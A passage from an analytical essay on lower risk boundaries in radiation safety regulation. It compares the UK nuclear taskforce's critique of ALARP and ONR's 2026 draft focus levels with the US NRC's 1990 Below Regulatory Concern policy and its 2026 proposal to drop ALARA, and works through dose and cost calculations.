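He also says that many operators give in because they expect adding a safeguard to take less effort than persuading ONR that they don't need it, and that inspectors can be willing to say a design isn't good enough without saying what would be. The sector's ALARP arguments are mostly qualitative. Operators routinely calculate how much risk a measure would remove but seldom compare that with its cost, so they have few figures for testing gross disproportion. In practice, the nuclear sector has taken gross disproportion to mean a factor of 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety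 Objective.

The lower boundary matters here because, according to Fingleton, operators and inspectors both treat the objectives as targets to reach. Defenders of the system reply that the objectives bind nobody and only guide inspectors on when to stop. Fingleton answers that ONR also describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that people take the words "target" and "objective" literally. Both sides may well be right, since the defenders are describing ONR's written policy and Fingleton is describing what happens in design offices.

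The evidence for the second description is limited, however. The taskforce gathered written submissions, held workshops and visited sites, but it does not cite individual submissions, partly so that people could speak openly. It does not report how many plants spent money solely to get under an objective. Many of its witnesses also pay for the safeguards and so have an interest in calling them excessive. The Review does offer a few case studies.

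### The filters and the lifting limit

Two of the case studies concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Hitachi-GE put it through generic design assessment, in which British regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it.

During that assessment the designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says that it reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv, the reduction is 0.0001 mSv a year. At a risk of 5% per sievert, that lowers the annual risk by 5 in a billion for each person who gets the full benefit. Among 10,000 such people, the filters would prevent one death every 20,000 years. At HSE's value of about £4 million for preventing a cancer death, they would be worth about £200 a year.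 A disproportion factor of 10 would raise this to £2,000.

On these figures the filters fail the ordinary ALARP test, so the operator could have refused them by doing the calculation, without a lower boundary. However, filters can also hold back radioactive material after an accident, and the case study puts no value on that. The example supports Fingleton's advice that operators should use cost-benefit analysis more often. It is weaker support for treating every risk below a line as ALARP, unless operators would find a line easier to defend than a calculation, which is quite possible.

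The other dispute was about lifting. Hitachi-GE had put the spent fuel pool on the reactor's operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing as good practice a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. An inspector suggested alternatives, including double lifting systems, ramps and major changes to the buildings. One of the ramps would have needed a structure 230 metres long, which in effect meant redesigning the whole site. Fingleton says the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

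In his account, that argument did not involve a dose objective. The inspectors relied on a rule from another plant, and a higher or firmer lower boundary would have helped Hitachi-GE only if it had also overridden good practice. HSE has always refused to let a low risk estimate do that. The designers also won, and the Review describes another successful challenge by the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. It pressed for proportionate earthquake controls on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. ALARP already lets operators refuse excessive measures, though few seem to have the staff or confidence to try.

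### A presumption instead of a safe harbour

Fingleton considered giving operators a "safe harbour", a level fixed in law at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. On balance, he decided against it because he thought ministerial directions to the regulators could create suitable presumptions instead.

Fingleton's Recommendation 6 is that the government should define which nuclear risks are tolerable and which are broadly acceptable, then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to presume that broadly acceptable risks are ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons to think otherwise. The same presumption would apply to ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", the international counterpart of ALARP for radiation. Fingleton doesn't say what would count as a compelling reason. Two obvious candidates are a remedy that costs almost nothing and a very large number of people at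 risk.

A direction of this kind binds regulators without changing the 1974 Act, so a court could still convict an operator whose risks were below the threshold. But inspectors bring most prosecutions, and under the direction they would start by presuming that such an operator had complied. For most operators, that presumption would feel much like a legal boundary.

The boundary would probably also have moved up, so operators would have got one that was higher as well as firmer. Fingleton calls the off-site objective overly conservative because it is less than a hundredth of the dose that the average person receives anyway, and its Recommendation 7 is that the regulators bring their numbers into line with international ones. The ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency recommend planning for a single site to expose members of the public to no more than 0.3 mSv a year. Canadian and Japanese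 operators typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

He wants ministers to set the line because regulators may not weigh the wider benefits of nuclear power in individual decisions. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, could generate about 12 terawatt hours a year. He estimates that this could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon from burning gas, along with the health damage from gas emissions. HSE had written in 2001 that such considerations were a matter for government rather than HSE.

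In Recommendation 8, Fingleton cites Lord Mance's criticism of the gross disproportion test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* and proposes regulations that would require only proportionate measures. This would change little at the lower boundary. But his list of relevant considerations includes whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, either entirely or "to a particular extent". An operator could use that to argue that a safety measure would reduce electricity output too much. ALARP already does little to restrain output, and this wording would weaken it further.

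### Replies from critics

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, academics at the University of Sussex, reject the government's whole programme of nuclear deregulation, arguing in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that it rests on assumption rather than evidence. They say the government plays down safety risks, denies that there are trade-offs and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect it also wants to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines, at a cost of over £5 billion a year.

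Their complaint about evidence is partly justified for the claim that operators treat the objectives as targets, which the taskforce supports with testimony but no measurements. The complaint is weaker for the filter case, where anyone can check the calculations. Adelard, which works on the assurance of control systems for nuclear plants and has long taken part in the regulatory process, is a more sympathetic critic. Its *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a response to the taskforce's interim report, grants that the report "makes some valid points".

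The taskforce relies heavily on a comparison with background radiation, which is also open to challenge. Radon in Cornwall gives people there about 8.3 mSv a year, so moving there from an average county adds 280 times the off-site objective of 0.02 mSv. This shows that 0.02 mSv is small, but under the test in Edwards an operator must still remove a small dose if the remedy is cheap enough, regardless of background radiation.

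### The government's response and its expert panel

The chancellor had accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in the 2025 Budget. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set out the details on 13 March 2026. Ministers announced an independent expert panel, which was to report by June 2026. They asked it to consider, among other things, whether it would be appropriate to direct ONR to deem risks at or below the broadly acceptable level to be ALARP unless there were "compelling reasons to the contrary". The earlier wording had included the word "strong". The government said it would take further action if the panel's statement did not achieve what Recommendation 6 intended.

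The panel also had to compare British nuclear regulators with those abroad and with British regulators of other hazardous industries and medical radiation. It had to judge whether HSE's framework properly balances the risks of nuclear technology against its benefits, and to consider whether the nuclear sector should derive numerical targets from the framework at all.

The UK government called the off-site objective of 0.02 mSv overly conservative, but told the panel not to change the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework with its numerical boundaries. If the boundary stays at 1 in a million and the risk at 5% per sievert, the dose has to be 0.02 mSv. The panel could recommend a higher dose only by no longer tying dose levels to HSE's boundary, or by finding that the risk to the public is lower for some other reason, such as exaggerated dose estimates.

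The government's reasoning has the same difficulty. It says that the current figure leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefits. Under the linear model, which it accepts as the best available, those upgrades have very small benefits, so the proper objection is that they cost too much. Britain's decision to keep the model sets it apart from the United States, where the nuclear regulator proposes to abolish ALARA, as Brumfiel reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

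In response to Recommendation 8, the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026, after a consultation that summer. It also promised that the change would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. The government can keep both promises if operators currently do more than the law requires and the new definition only stops them from doing so. But if the definition lowers the ratio of cost to benefit at which a safety measure stops being required, some measures that are now compulsory will become optional, and protection will fall at least slightly.

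In the meantime, ministers offered the industry *Ways of Working*, a set of principles for applying ALARP that government, regulators and industry had agreed. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) presents them mainly as a reminder of best practice for a sector with many newcomers. The government also plans to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work.

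The panel's deadline had passed by 30 September, when *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Clarifications of risk definitions were among the items more than 90 days late, which fits a June deadline. According to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), a different panel oversees the reforms as a whole, meeting quarterly under Lord Vallance and reporting to the prime minister's office.

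### Regulatory Focus Levels

ONR began revising its principles in September 2025, two months before the taskforce's final report (ONR, 2025), and published a draft for consultation on 27 July 2026 (ONR, 2026). The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR said it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings and publish the final principles by the end of 2026. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected month.

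In the draft, ONR renames the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and the numerical targets "risk indicators". It states that the new levels are not targets for duty holders, who may choose the risk measures that suit their operations. ONR is responding almost word for word to the taskforce's complaint about names. It also raises four of the doses.

| What the level covers | Objective in 2014 (mSv) | Focus level in the 2026 draft (mSv) | Increase |
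|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, employees on the site who do not work with radiation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
| Normal operation, people off the site | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5-fold |
| Faults that the plant's design must cope with, people on the site | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5-fold |
| Faults that the plant's design must cope with, people off the site | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10-fold |

The list of changes does not include the 1 mSv objective for radiation workers, which presumably stays where it is.

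ONR instructs inspectors that once a plant meets the levels, they "should not seek additional safety improvements", even where some further reduction in risk is technically possible. The full draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets one condition, that the estimate of risk must be credible. Inspectors may check the estimate and the arguments behind it, but should otherwise leave the operator alone. The operator's legal duty to reduce risks ALARP is unchanged.

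The draft is weaker in law than the taskforce's presumption but in one way more generous to operators. Suppose that 100 neighbours each receive 0.05 mSv a year and that a £500 repair would halve the dose. The repair would prevent 0.000125 expected deaths a year, worth £500 at HSE's value for cancer, so it would pay for itself in a year. Under the presumption, ONR could treat such a cheap repair as a compelling reason to act, but under the draft the inspector should not ask for it. The law would still require the operator to carry out the repair, but nobody would check. The draft is weaker in law because it leaves open whether an operator below the line has met its duty, whereas the presumption would commit ONR to the view that it had. If something went wrong, an operator could not use the draft's focus level as proof of compliance.

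An inspector may also find that a plant's off-site dose has gradually risen from 0.02 to 0.09 mSv. The instruction might not forbid an objection, since objecting to a deterioration is different from seeking an improvement, but it hardly encourages one. ONR requires operators to justify temporary periods of heightened risk. Operators cannot rely solely on these periods being short, and should expect suspicion if they keep extending them. This would make it harder to use the reverse ALARP argument that an old plant will soon close anyway. For a permanent rise that stays below the focus level, however, the general duty seems to be the main protection.

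### Two lower boundaries for the same neighbour

ONR says it chose 0.1 mSv after considering potential doses around nuclear sites, existing and modern designs, and the accuracy of dose measurements. For employees who do not work with radiation, it chose 0.5 mSv, half the 1 mSv that controls should make unlikely under an official code of practice. These are sensible considerations for an inspectorate, because inspectors can do little to enforce a level of 0.02 mSv if instruments can barely detect it against a background more than a hundred times larger.

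None of these reasons concerns the risk of death, however, and the full draft still defines the focus level in those terms. ONR describes it as the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, and repeats HSE's figure of 1 in a million for that boundary. A dose of 0.1 mSv carries a risk of

0.0001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

The draft therefore contains two lower boundaries for a person living beside a nuclear site, one five times the other. ONR could reconcile them if operators' calculations overstated real doses about fivefold, but it does not claim this in its consultation document. It could also say openly that it now accepts a higher risk from routine radiation. Much of the industry would like regulators to move that way. On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, called on the ICRP and national regulators to adopt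 a simpler approach to very low doses, so that resources go where they give real protection.

The two figures agree for accidents. The draft's focus level for an individual's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear accident is 1 in a million, against a Basic Safety Level of 1 in 10,000. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the focus level is 1 in 10 million and the Basic Safety Level is 1 in 100,000. In addition to these numerical levels, ONR expects safety cases for the worst accidents to show that large or early releases of radioactive material are either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

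### The effect on headroom

The restored share of headroom is at most the lower boundary divided by the upper limit. With the public's legal limit of 1 mSv as the upper limit, that maximum is 2% for the old objective of 0.02 mSv and 10% for the new focus level of 0.1 mSv. HSE's general figures gave 1%, because HSE's upper limit is twice the risk from 1 mSv.

These maximums apply to a plant that could reasonably reduce its off-site dose to almost nothing. The table shows what happens at other plants if operators stop at the boundary.

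| Lowest reasonably practicable dose (mSv) | Restored share at 0.02 mSv | Restored share at 0.1 mSv | Possible rise in dose under the new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 20-fold |
| 0.02 | 0% | 8.2% | 5-fold |
| 0.05 | 0% | 5.3% | 2-fold |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | none |

The main change is in the middle rows, which cover plants whose lowest reasonably practicable dose lies between 0.02 and 0.1 mSv. Under the old objective, ONR could require these plants to reduce doses to that level, so they had no headroom, whereas the draft gives them some.

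The legal limit may also be the wrong upper limit to use. The ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency recommend that designers plan for no more than 0.3 mSv from a single site. If designers do so, a pure threshold rule would in practice leave them the headroom below 0.3 mSv, and ONR would be restoring up to 33% of what a continuous duty takes away, rather than 7%.

The change looks much smaller in money and lives. Raising a neighbour's dose from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year adds 4 in a million to their annual risk of death, which is worth £16 a year at HSE's value for cancer deaths. If 100 people receive that dose, that amounts to one extra death every 2,500 years, and avoiding it justifies spending £1,600 a year. Hardly any change to a nuclear plant costs so little. For 10,000 people, the figures are one death every 25 years and £160,000 a year, and a continuous duty might require a useful safety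 improvement. The focus level applies to the most exposed people off the site, who will usually be few, and the ICRP advises caution about adding up tiny doses over large populations because the linear model is so uncertain at those doses. But ONR's draft sets the same off-site dose level however many people live nearby.

### When operators treat the boundary as a goal

All of these calculations assume that an operator either stops at the boundary or ignores it. The taskforce's testimony suggests a third possibility, that the boundary leads operators to reduce risk further than they otherwise would. At a plant where the lowest reasonably practicable dose is 0.05 mSv, ALARP lets the operator stop there, above the old objective. If the operator believes that ONR expects 0.02 mSv, it will pay for further measures whose costs are out of proportion to their benefits. The boundary then restores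 no headroom and makes the plant safer than the law requires.

This is a small gain for the neighbours, lowering each person's risk by about 1.5 in a million a year. The benefit to the public as a whole is less clear, because the operator could have spent the money on more dangerous hazards, and if the expense leads Britain to build fewer reactors and burn more gas, people elsewhere will breathe dirtier air.

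If the taskforce is right about this behaviour, ONR's new figures will matter more than its description of them implies. An operator that follows ALARP and treats the boundary as guidance for inspectors would keep a plant at 0.05 mSv, whereas one that aims for whatever number ONR publishes would now aim for 0.1 mSv instead of 0.02 mSv, a fivefold increase. The stronger the evidence that operators treated the old objectives as targets, the more doses from new plants should rise when ONR relaxes those objectives.

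Renaming the objectives may not end the habit. According to Fingleton, operators add safeguards because arguing with the regulator costs more. The draft makes the reward for getting under the line clearer than before. An operator whose design is at 0.12 mSv can still expect questions about what more it could do, but a credible estimate of 0.09 mSv would avoid them. A developer that fears delay will find it worth paying for that reduction, even if ALARP would not require it, and may then see little reason to go lower. In September the regulators told ministers how they intended to speed up the licensing of new projects, as World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported. If licensing became quick and predictable on both sides of the line, developers would have less reason to design to it.

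## United States radiation rules of 1990 and 2026

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials in the United States, announced that it would exempt some radiation sources from regulation if the doses were low enough. Congress revoked the policy two years later. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its dose limits and abolish the general duty to reduce doses below them. The 1990 policy allowed exemptions only at doses well under the public dose limit, whereas the 2026 proposal would end the duty to reduce doses at the limit itself.

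American regulators measure dose in rem. One rem is 10 mSv, and one millirem (mrem) is 0.01 mSv. The American limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, two and a half times the British limit. The limit for members of the public is 100 mrem (1 mSv) a year, the same as in Britain.

### Why the linear model has no stopping point

ALARA, the radiation counterpart of ALARP, goes back to 1959, when the ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable". The ICRP later replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable" so that cost could be considered. American companies, hospitals and universities that hold NRC licences must keep doses to workers and the public ALARA as well as under the limits.

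The duty goes together with the linear no-threshold model, in which no dose is free of risk. The best evidence for the model comes from atomic bomb survivors, among whom cancers increase in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, according to the ICRP, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

More data would not easily solve this. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. At the usual rate of 5 deaths per 10,000 people per rem, a dose of 1 rem raises that to 20.05%. To have an even chance of detecting the difference, a study would need roughly five million people who had received the dose and five million who had not. Even then, slightly more smoking in one group could produce a difference that large.

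If radiation caused no cancer below some threshold dose, regulators could stop requiring reductions at that dose without harming anyone's health. If low doses were beneficial, as some scientists believe, reducing them would do harm. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to drop the linear model, partly on the ground that low doses are beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported using that idea in regulation.

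Under the linear model, avoiding a rem reduces a worker's risk by the same amount whether the dose falls from 5 rem to 4 or from 1 rem to 0. The model therefore provides no point at which to stop reducing exposure, and regulators have to choose one. They can set a dollar value on each unit of dose avoided, or ignore doses below a certain level.

Putting a dollar value on avoided dose gives a plant a point at which it can stop reducing dose. Suppose a plant can avoid some of its workers' dose for $1,000 per person-rem, some more for $4,000 and the rest for $20,000. (A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.) If avoiding a person-rem is worth $5,200, the plant should adopt the first two measures and reject the third, even though the third would also prevent some cancers. ALARA has always allowed plants to reject measures on these grounds. When the NRC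 rejected the petitions in 2021, it said that a licensee complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach the lowest possible dose or use every possible method.

### Below Regulatory Concern

The 1990 policy of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was to ignore low doses. In 1985 Congress had told the NRC to set up procedures for exempting waste with so little radioactivity that it needed no special disposal, and the NRC issued a policy on such waste in 1986. Its policy statement of 3 July 1990, "Below Regulatory Concern", extended this approach to other uses of radioactive material.

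The NRC had four kinds of exemption in mind. Owners could have released slightly contaminated land and buildings for any use, and manufacturers could have sold consumer products containing small amounts of radioactive material. Licensees could have sent very weakly radioactive waste to ordinary landfills, or recycled slightly contaminated equipment and metal. The policy exempted nothing by itself, so the NRC would still have had to approve each practice, its term for a type of activity that exposes people to radiation.

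A practice would normally qualify only if the people most affected received no more than 10 mrem a year from it. For practices that spread radioactive material widely, such as consumer products and recycling, the NRC set an interim figure of 1 mrem until it knew more about how exposures from several practices might combine. At the usual estimate of risk per unit of dose, the yearly risk is 5 in a million from 10 mrem and 1 in 2 million from 1 mrem. For comparison, the average American received about 300 mrem a year from natural sources.

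Ten millirem is 0.1 mSv, the level at which ONR now proposes that British inspectors stop asking for improvements near nuclear sites. The American boundary would have had more legal force. A British operator below ONR's level still holds a licence and has a legal duty to reduce risk, whereas material exempted in the United States would have left regulatory control, and whoever acquired it might not have known it was radioactive.

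### The cap on collective dose

The NRC also set a criterion for collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone affected. Each practice was to cause no more than 1,000 person-rem a year. Under the linear model that amounts to

1,000 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.5 deaths a year.

A practice could reach the cap by giving 10 mrem to 100,000 people or 1 mrem to a million. A product that gave 1 mrem to each of the 250 million Americans of the time would have met the individual criterion, but the cap would have ruled it out because it would have caused 250,000 person-rem, or about 125 deaths a year. A boundary based only on individual risk lacks this protection, and ONR's draft has no equivalent for routine off-site doses.

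In calculating collective dose for the cap, the NRC was prepared to leave out anyone who received less than 0.1 mrem a year, because it thought that including such small doses would suggest more certainty than the science supported. A product that gave every American slightly less than that would have met the cap because its collective dose would have counted as zero, even though, under the linear model, it would have caused about 12 deaths a year.

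The cap also applied to each practice separately. Twenty exempted practices, each just within it, could together have caused ten deaths a year, and someone who received 10 mrem from each of ten practices would have reached the 100 mrem public limit that the NRC adopted in 1991. An applicant might also have split one large practice into several small ones. The NRC said it would define practices so as to prevent such splitting, but it set no overall cap on exempted practices. The lack of an overall cap would also matter for AI if regulators exempted many models that each fell below a boundary.

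International guidance was stricter. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advised that regulators could exempt a practice without further analysis if it gave individuals a dose of around 1 mrem a year and caused a collective dose of no more than about 100 person-rem. The NRC's ordinary criteria were ten times higher for both individual and collective doses.

### How Congress revoked the policy

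Environmental groups and many state governments opposed the policy. They objected that the NRC was accepting deaths that its own model predicted, and that people could not avoid or consent to radiation from an unmarked landfill or a frying pan made from recycled metal. They also feared that small exposures would add up. Several states passed laws to keep regulating exempted waste within their borders.

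The NRC could reply that a risk of 5 in a million was small compared with other risks people accept, and that money spent on guarding nearly harmless waste could protect more people elsewhere. This was a good argument about cost, but it left the complaint about consent unresolved. In 1991 the NRC put the policy on hold and tried to negotiate a consensus, but failed.

Congress nullified both the 1986 and 1990 policy statements in section 2901 of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The section also preserved states' power to regulate the disposal and off-site incineration of any low-level waste that the NRC later exempted. Congress did not ban exemptions altogether, and the NRC continued to grant them case by case.

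The policy was on hold within about a year, so nobody learned whether licensees would have let doses rise to 10 mrem. The episode does suggest that a lower boundary can fail politically, even when the individual risk is tiny and a cap on collective dose supports it, if the people who bear the risk get no say and little of the benefit.

### The proposal of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, as part of a plan to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses that would settle whether a licensee had done enough. The NRC (2026) announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and allowed 45 days for comment after formal publication.

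The rule was still pending on 27 August, when Brumfiel reported that the NRC was preparing to abandon ALARA. The proposed changes would take effect 30 days after the NRC published a final version.

The NRC complains that licensees and regulators have often applied duties to reduce dose "without a reasonable stopping point". It says the test of reasonableness has gradually given way to an expectation that licensees should use every possible way of reducing dose. It also says that ALARA leaves too much to individual inspectors' judgement, which makes enforcement inconsistent. Fingleton made much the same complaint about ALARP in Britain.

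The best evidence the NRC offers is the amount that licensees are willing to pay to avoid a person-rem. Licensees set their own figures, which vary widely but generally exceed the NRC's by a significant amount. Many licensees therefore do more than the NRC's valuation justifies, but their reasons are unclear. Some may fear enforcement, while others may be counting benefits such as easier maintenance and better relations with workers.

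The NRC could have kept ALARA and told inspectors to accept its price. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, an Associated Press story (McDermott, 2026), reports that Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify the word "reasonable" instead of scrapping the duty. The NRC considered a clarification and concluded that it would not solve the problem permanently. It doesn't report having tried one.

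### What the NRC concluded about the science

The NRC says there is no scientific consensus that a threshold dose for cancer exists, and it cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies that found any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. It therefore rejected a system based only on fixed limits as unsupported by the evidence, and reaffirmed the linear model as the best available for setting standards.

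This makes the proposal harder to justify on scientific grounds. If radiation were harmless below 5 rem, abolishing ALARA would cost workers nothing. Under the model that the NRC has kept, a worker who receives 5 rem runs a risk of

5 rem × 0.0005 per rem = 0.0025, or 1 in 400,

of eventually dying of cancer from that year's dose. HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000.

The NRC said in its press release that its limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. This claim is easier to defend for the public limit than for the workers' limit, which is five times the highest threshold that the 2020 review considered possible. A worker at the limit would also accumulate 10 rem in two years, which is about the dose at which an effect is visible in the bomb survivors. However, the survivors received their dose all at once, and a dose spread over years may do less harm.

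The NRC's main argument is legal and economic. The law requires it to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and it maintains that the dose limits alone do this. On that view, the purpose of going below the public limit is to leave a margin against exceeding it, and reducing cancer risk further is not a reason to require more. A continuous duty to reduce risk assumes that lowering cancer risk justifies further requirements even when doses are already below the limit.

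### The graded approach

The NRC would replace ALARA with a requirement that licensees use procedures, engineering controls and a "graded approach to dose management" to keep doses within the limits. Under a graded approach, precautions increase as the expected dose rises. Most of the NRC's examples for workers come from its existing rules.

| Worker's expected dose in a year | What the licensee must do |
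|---|---|
| Any | Survey for radiation, control access, store material properly, put up signs and labels |
| Above 0.1 rem | Train the worker |
| Above 0.5 rem | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem | Use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |

Training and monitoring may well lead people to take more care, but a licensee can do both without reducing anyone's dose. A worker's dose can rise from 0.6 to 4 rem without passing any of these levels. The NRC says that further measures, such as shielding and more detailed planning of the work, would apply as doses approached the limit, to prevent doses from exceeding it. Guidance would describe these measures.

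The NRC also plans to let licensees decide on further measures by comparing costs and benefits. It gives $5,200 in 2014 dollars as an example of a reasonable value for avoiding one person-rem. The figure comes from multiplying the value of preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem, so it depends on the linear model. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, it implies about $10 million per death prevented.

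Suppose 20 workers each receive 1 rem a year from a maintenance job, and better shielding would halve their doses. The shielding would save 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000 at $5,200 per person-rem. If it costs $80,000 a year, a licensee following the guidance could refuse it. A British employer might have to buy it under the gross disproportion test. Many American licensees would also buy it today, since they value dose reduction at more than $5,200 per person-rem.

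If the shielding costs only $30,000 a year, the cost-benefit comparison favours buying it, but it is less clear that the licensee would have to. The NRC describes the comparison as an acceptable way to justify refusing measures that cost too much. The proposed regulation only requires the licensee to keep doses within the limits, and 1 rem is far below the limit for workers. Unless the final guidance says that licensees must adopt measures that pass the comparison, they could use it to justify refusing expensive measures but would not have to adopt cheap ones.

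The same ambiguity affects the claim that the proposal fits international commitments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States has joined, includes ALARA. The NRC argues that the graded approach satisfies ALARA because it applies what radiation specialists now call optimisation. But the IAEA defines optimisation as finding the level of protection at which doses are as low as reasonably achievable. The graded approach would come close to that if it required a cost-benefit test, but not if it only required doses to stay under the limit.

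### A different boundary for the public

Under the NRC's guidance, licensees would not need to analyse doses to members of the public below 25 mrem a year, a quarter of the limit. For doses of 25 mrem or more, a cost-benefit analysis would be one acceptable approach. The NRC considers this cautious enough because licensees usually calculate the dose to a hypothetical person who receives more than any real neighbour.

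Twenty-five millirem is two and a half times the main individual criterion of 1990, and the 2026 rules have no collective cap. The cost-benefit test counts person-rem, so it reflects the number of people exposed, but it applies only where someone's projected dose reaches 25 mrem. If 10,000 people each received 20 mrem a year, the total would be 200 person-rem, which the NRC values at about $1 million, yet a licensee could follow the guidance without looking for ways to reduce the doses. So many people are unlikely to receive doses that high near a power station, because the dose falls quickly with distance. The missing cap therefore matters less here than it would for consumer products.

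The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 mrem a year, and licensees could apply for a higher one if they could justify it. The NRC calculates that 70 years at 25 mrem would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer, compared with about 0.04 points at 10 mrem. The Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities for its 1989 emissions rules and found that most gave nobody more than 1 mrem a year and none exceeded 10. The present constraint therefore seems to restrict few licensees, so raising it is less dangerous than it would otherwise be, but there is also less need to do so.

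Even the upper limit would become less firm. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory had suggested raising the public limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC declined to raise it in general, but it would let any licensee apply for a higher limit at a particular site and would remove the present 500 mrem ceiling on such requests. Applicants would have to show why they needed the higher limit and why it would still protect the public.

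### Carrying unused dose forward

The NRC's proposal would also let a licensee carry forward the unused part of a worker's annual dose limit. A worker who had received less than the limit in earlier years could then exceed 5 rem in a year. The worker's dose could not exceed 10 rem in any one year or 25 rem over five years.

A worker who received 1 rem in each of the past four years would have 21 rem left within the five-year total, so they could receive the maximum of 10 rem this year. Their total for the most recent four years would then be 13 rem, so they could receive another 10 rem next year. Under the linear model, each 10-rem year carries a risk of 1 in 200. The licensee would have to tell the worker in advance about the expected dose and its risks, and could not use the procedure for minors or for women who had declared a pregnancy.

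This resembles the chemical plant that installed better valves and then doubled its output, because keeping doses low in earlier years permits a higher dose later. The NRC reasons that the annual limits exist to control lifetime risk, so a year above the limit is acceptable if doses in other years are low enough. It notes that licensees now avoid exceeding the limit by adding shielding or spreading a job over more workers.

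The effect on health depends on whether the licensee stops spreading the dose among workers or leaves out shielding. Under the linear model, giving one worker 10 rem instead of splitting it between two is unfair to that worker but doesn't change the expected number of deaths. Leaving out shielding raises the total dose and therefore, under the same model, the expected number of deaths. Licensees have had a more burdensome procedure for planned doses of up to 10 rem since 1991 and have never used it, which suggests that demand is low, though the NRC designed the new procedure to be easier.

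### How much headroom the two schemes restore

The table shows the largest share of headroom each scheme could restore for public exposure, with an upper limit of 100 mrem.

| Scheme | Lower boundary (mrem a year) | Yearly risk at the boundary | Largest restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 policy, widely distributed material | 1 | 0.5 in a million | 1% |
| 1990 policy, other practices | 10 | 5 in a million | 10% |
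| 2026 proposal, if cost-benefit tests are compulsory from 25 mrem | 25 | 12.5 in a million | 25% |
| 2026 proposal, if the limit is the only duty | 100 | 50 in a million | 100% |

The last row differs in kind from the others because its boundary equals the limit, so a licensee regains all of the headroom however low the achievable dose is. For workers, the proposal names no dose below which a licensee may skip the cost-benefit test. If the test is compulsory, the proposal would preserve a weaker form of continuous duty. If the test is optional, a licensee that could reasonably keep its workers at 0.2 rem could let them receive twenty-five times as much.

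### Whether doses would rise towards the limits

The NRC expects little change because existing radiation protection programmes would satisfy the new rule and licensees could keep them. McDermott reported that the agency also notes that work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, because licensees must restrict access and carry out more surveys. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that plants would keep looking for ways to reduce doses and would not "let everything run up to the limits".

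These incentives don't cover every dose. A plant saves money by keeping radiation out of areas where people often work. It gains less from shielding a place that a contractor enters once a year, and emissions beyond the fence don't slow down its staff. The incentives are probably strongest at existing reactors, where the shielding is already in place. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects the main changes at companies designing small new reactors, which haven't decided how much shielding to install.

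The NRC says workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limits because of licensees' efforts to manage dose, "which are generally founded on ALARA practices". This also weakens the NRC's case, because low doses under ALARA are poor evidence that doses would stay low without it.

Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, raised a related concern with McDermott. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC had earlier decided against adopting that figure, partly because workers were already receiving less under ALARA. Without ALARA, the 5 rem limit would have to keep doses down on its own for the first time, and Higley thinks the United States may then need to match the international figure.

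Higley, speaking personally, also sees merit in parts of the proposal. A worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation. This is a good example of bad practice under ALARA, but a weaker argument for abolishing the duty, because a measure that does the worker more harm than good is not reasonable.

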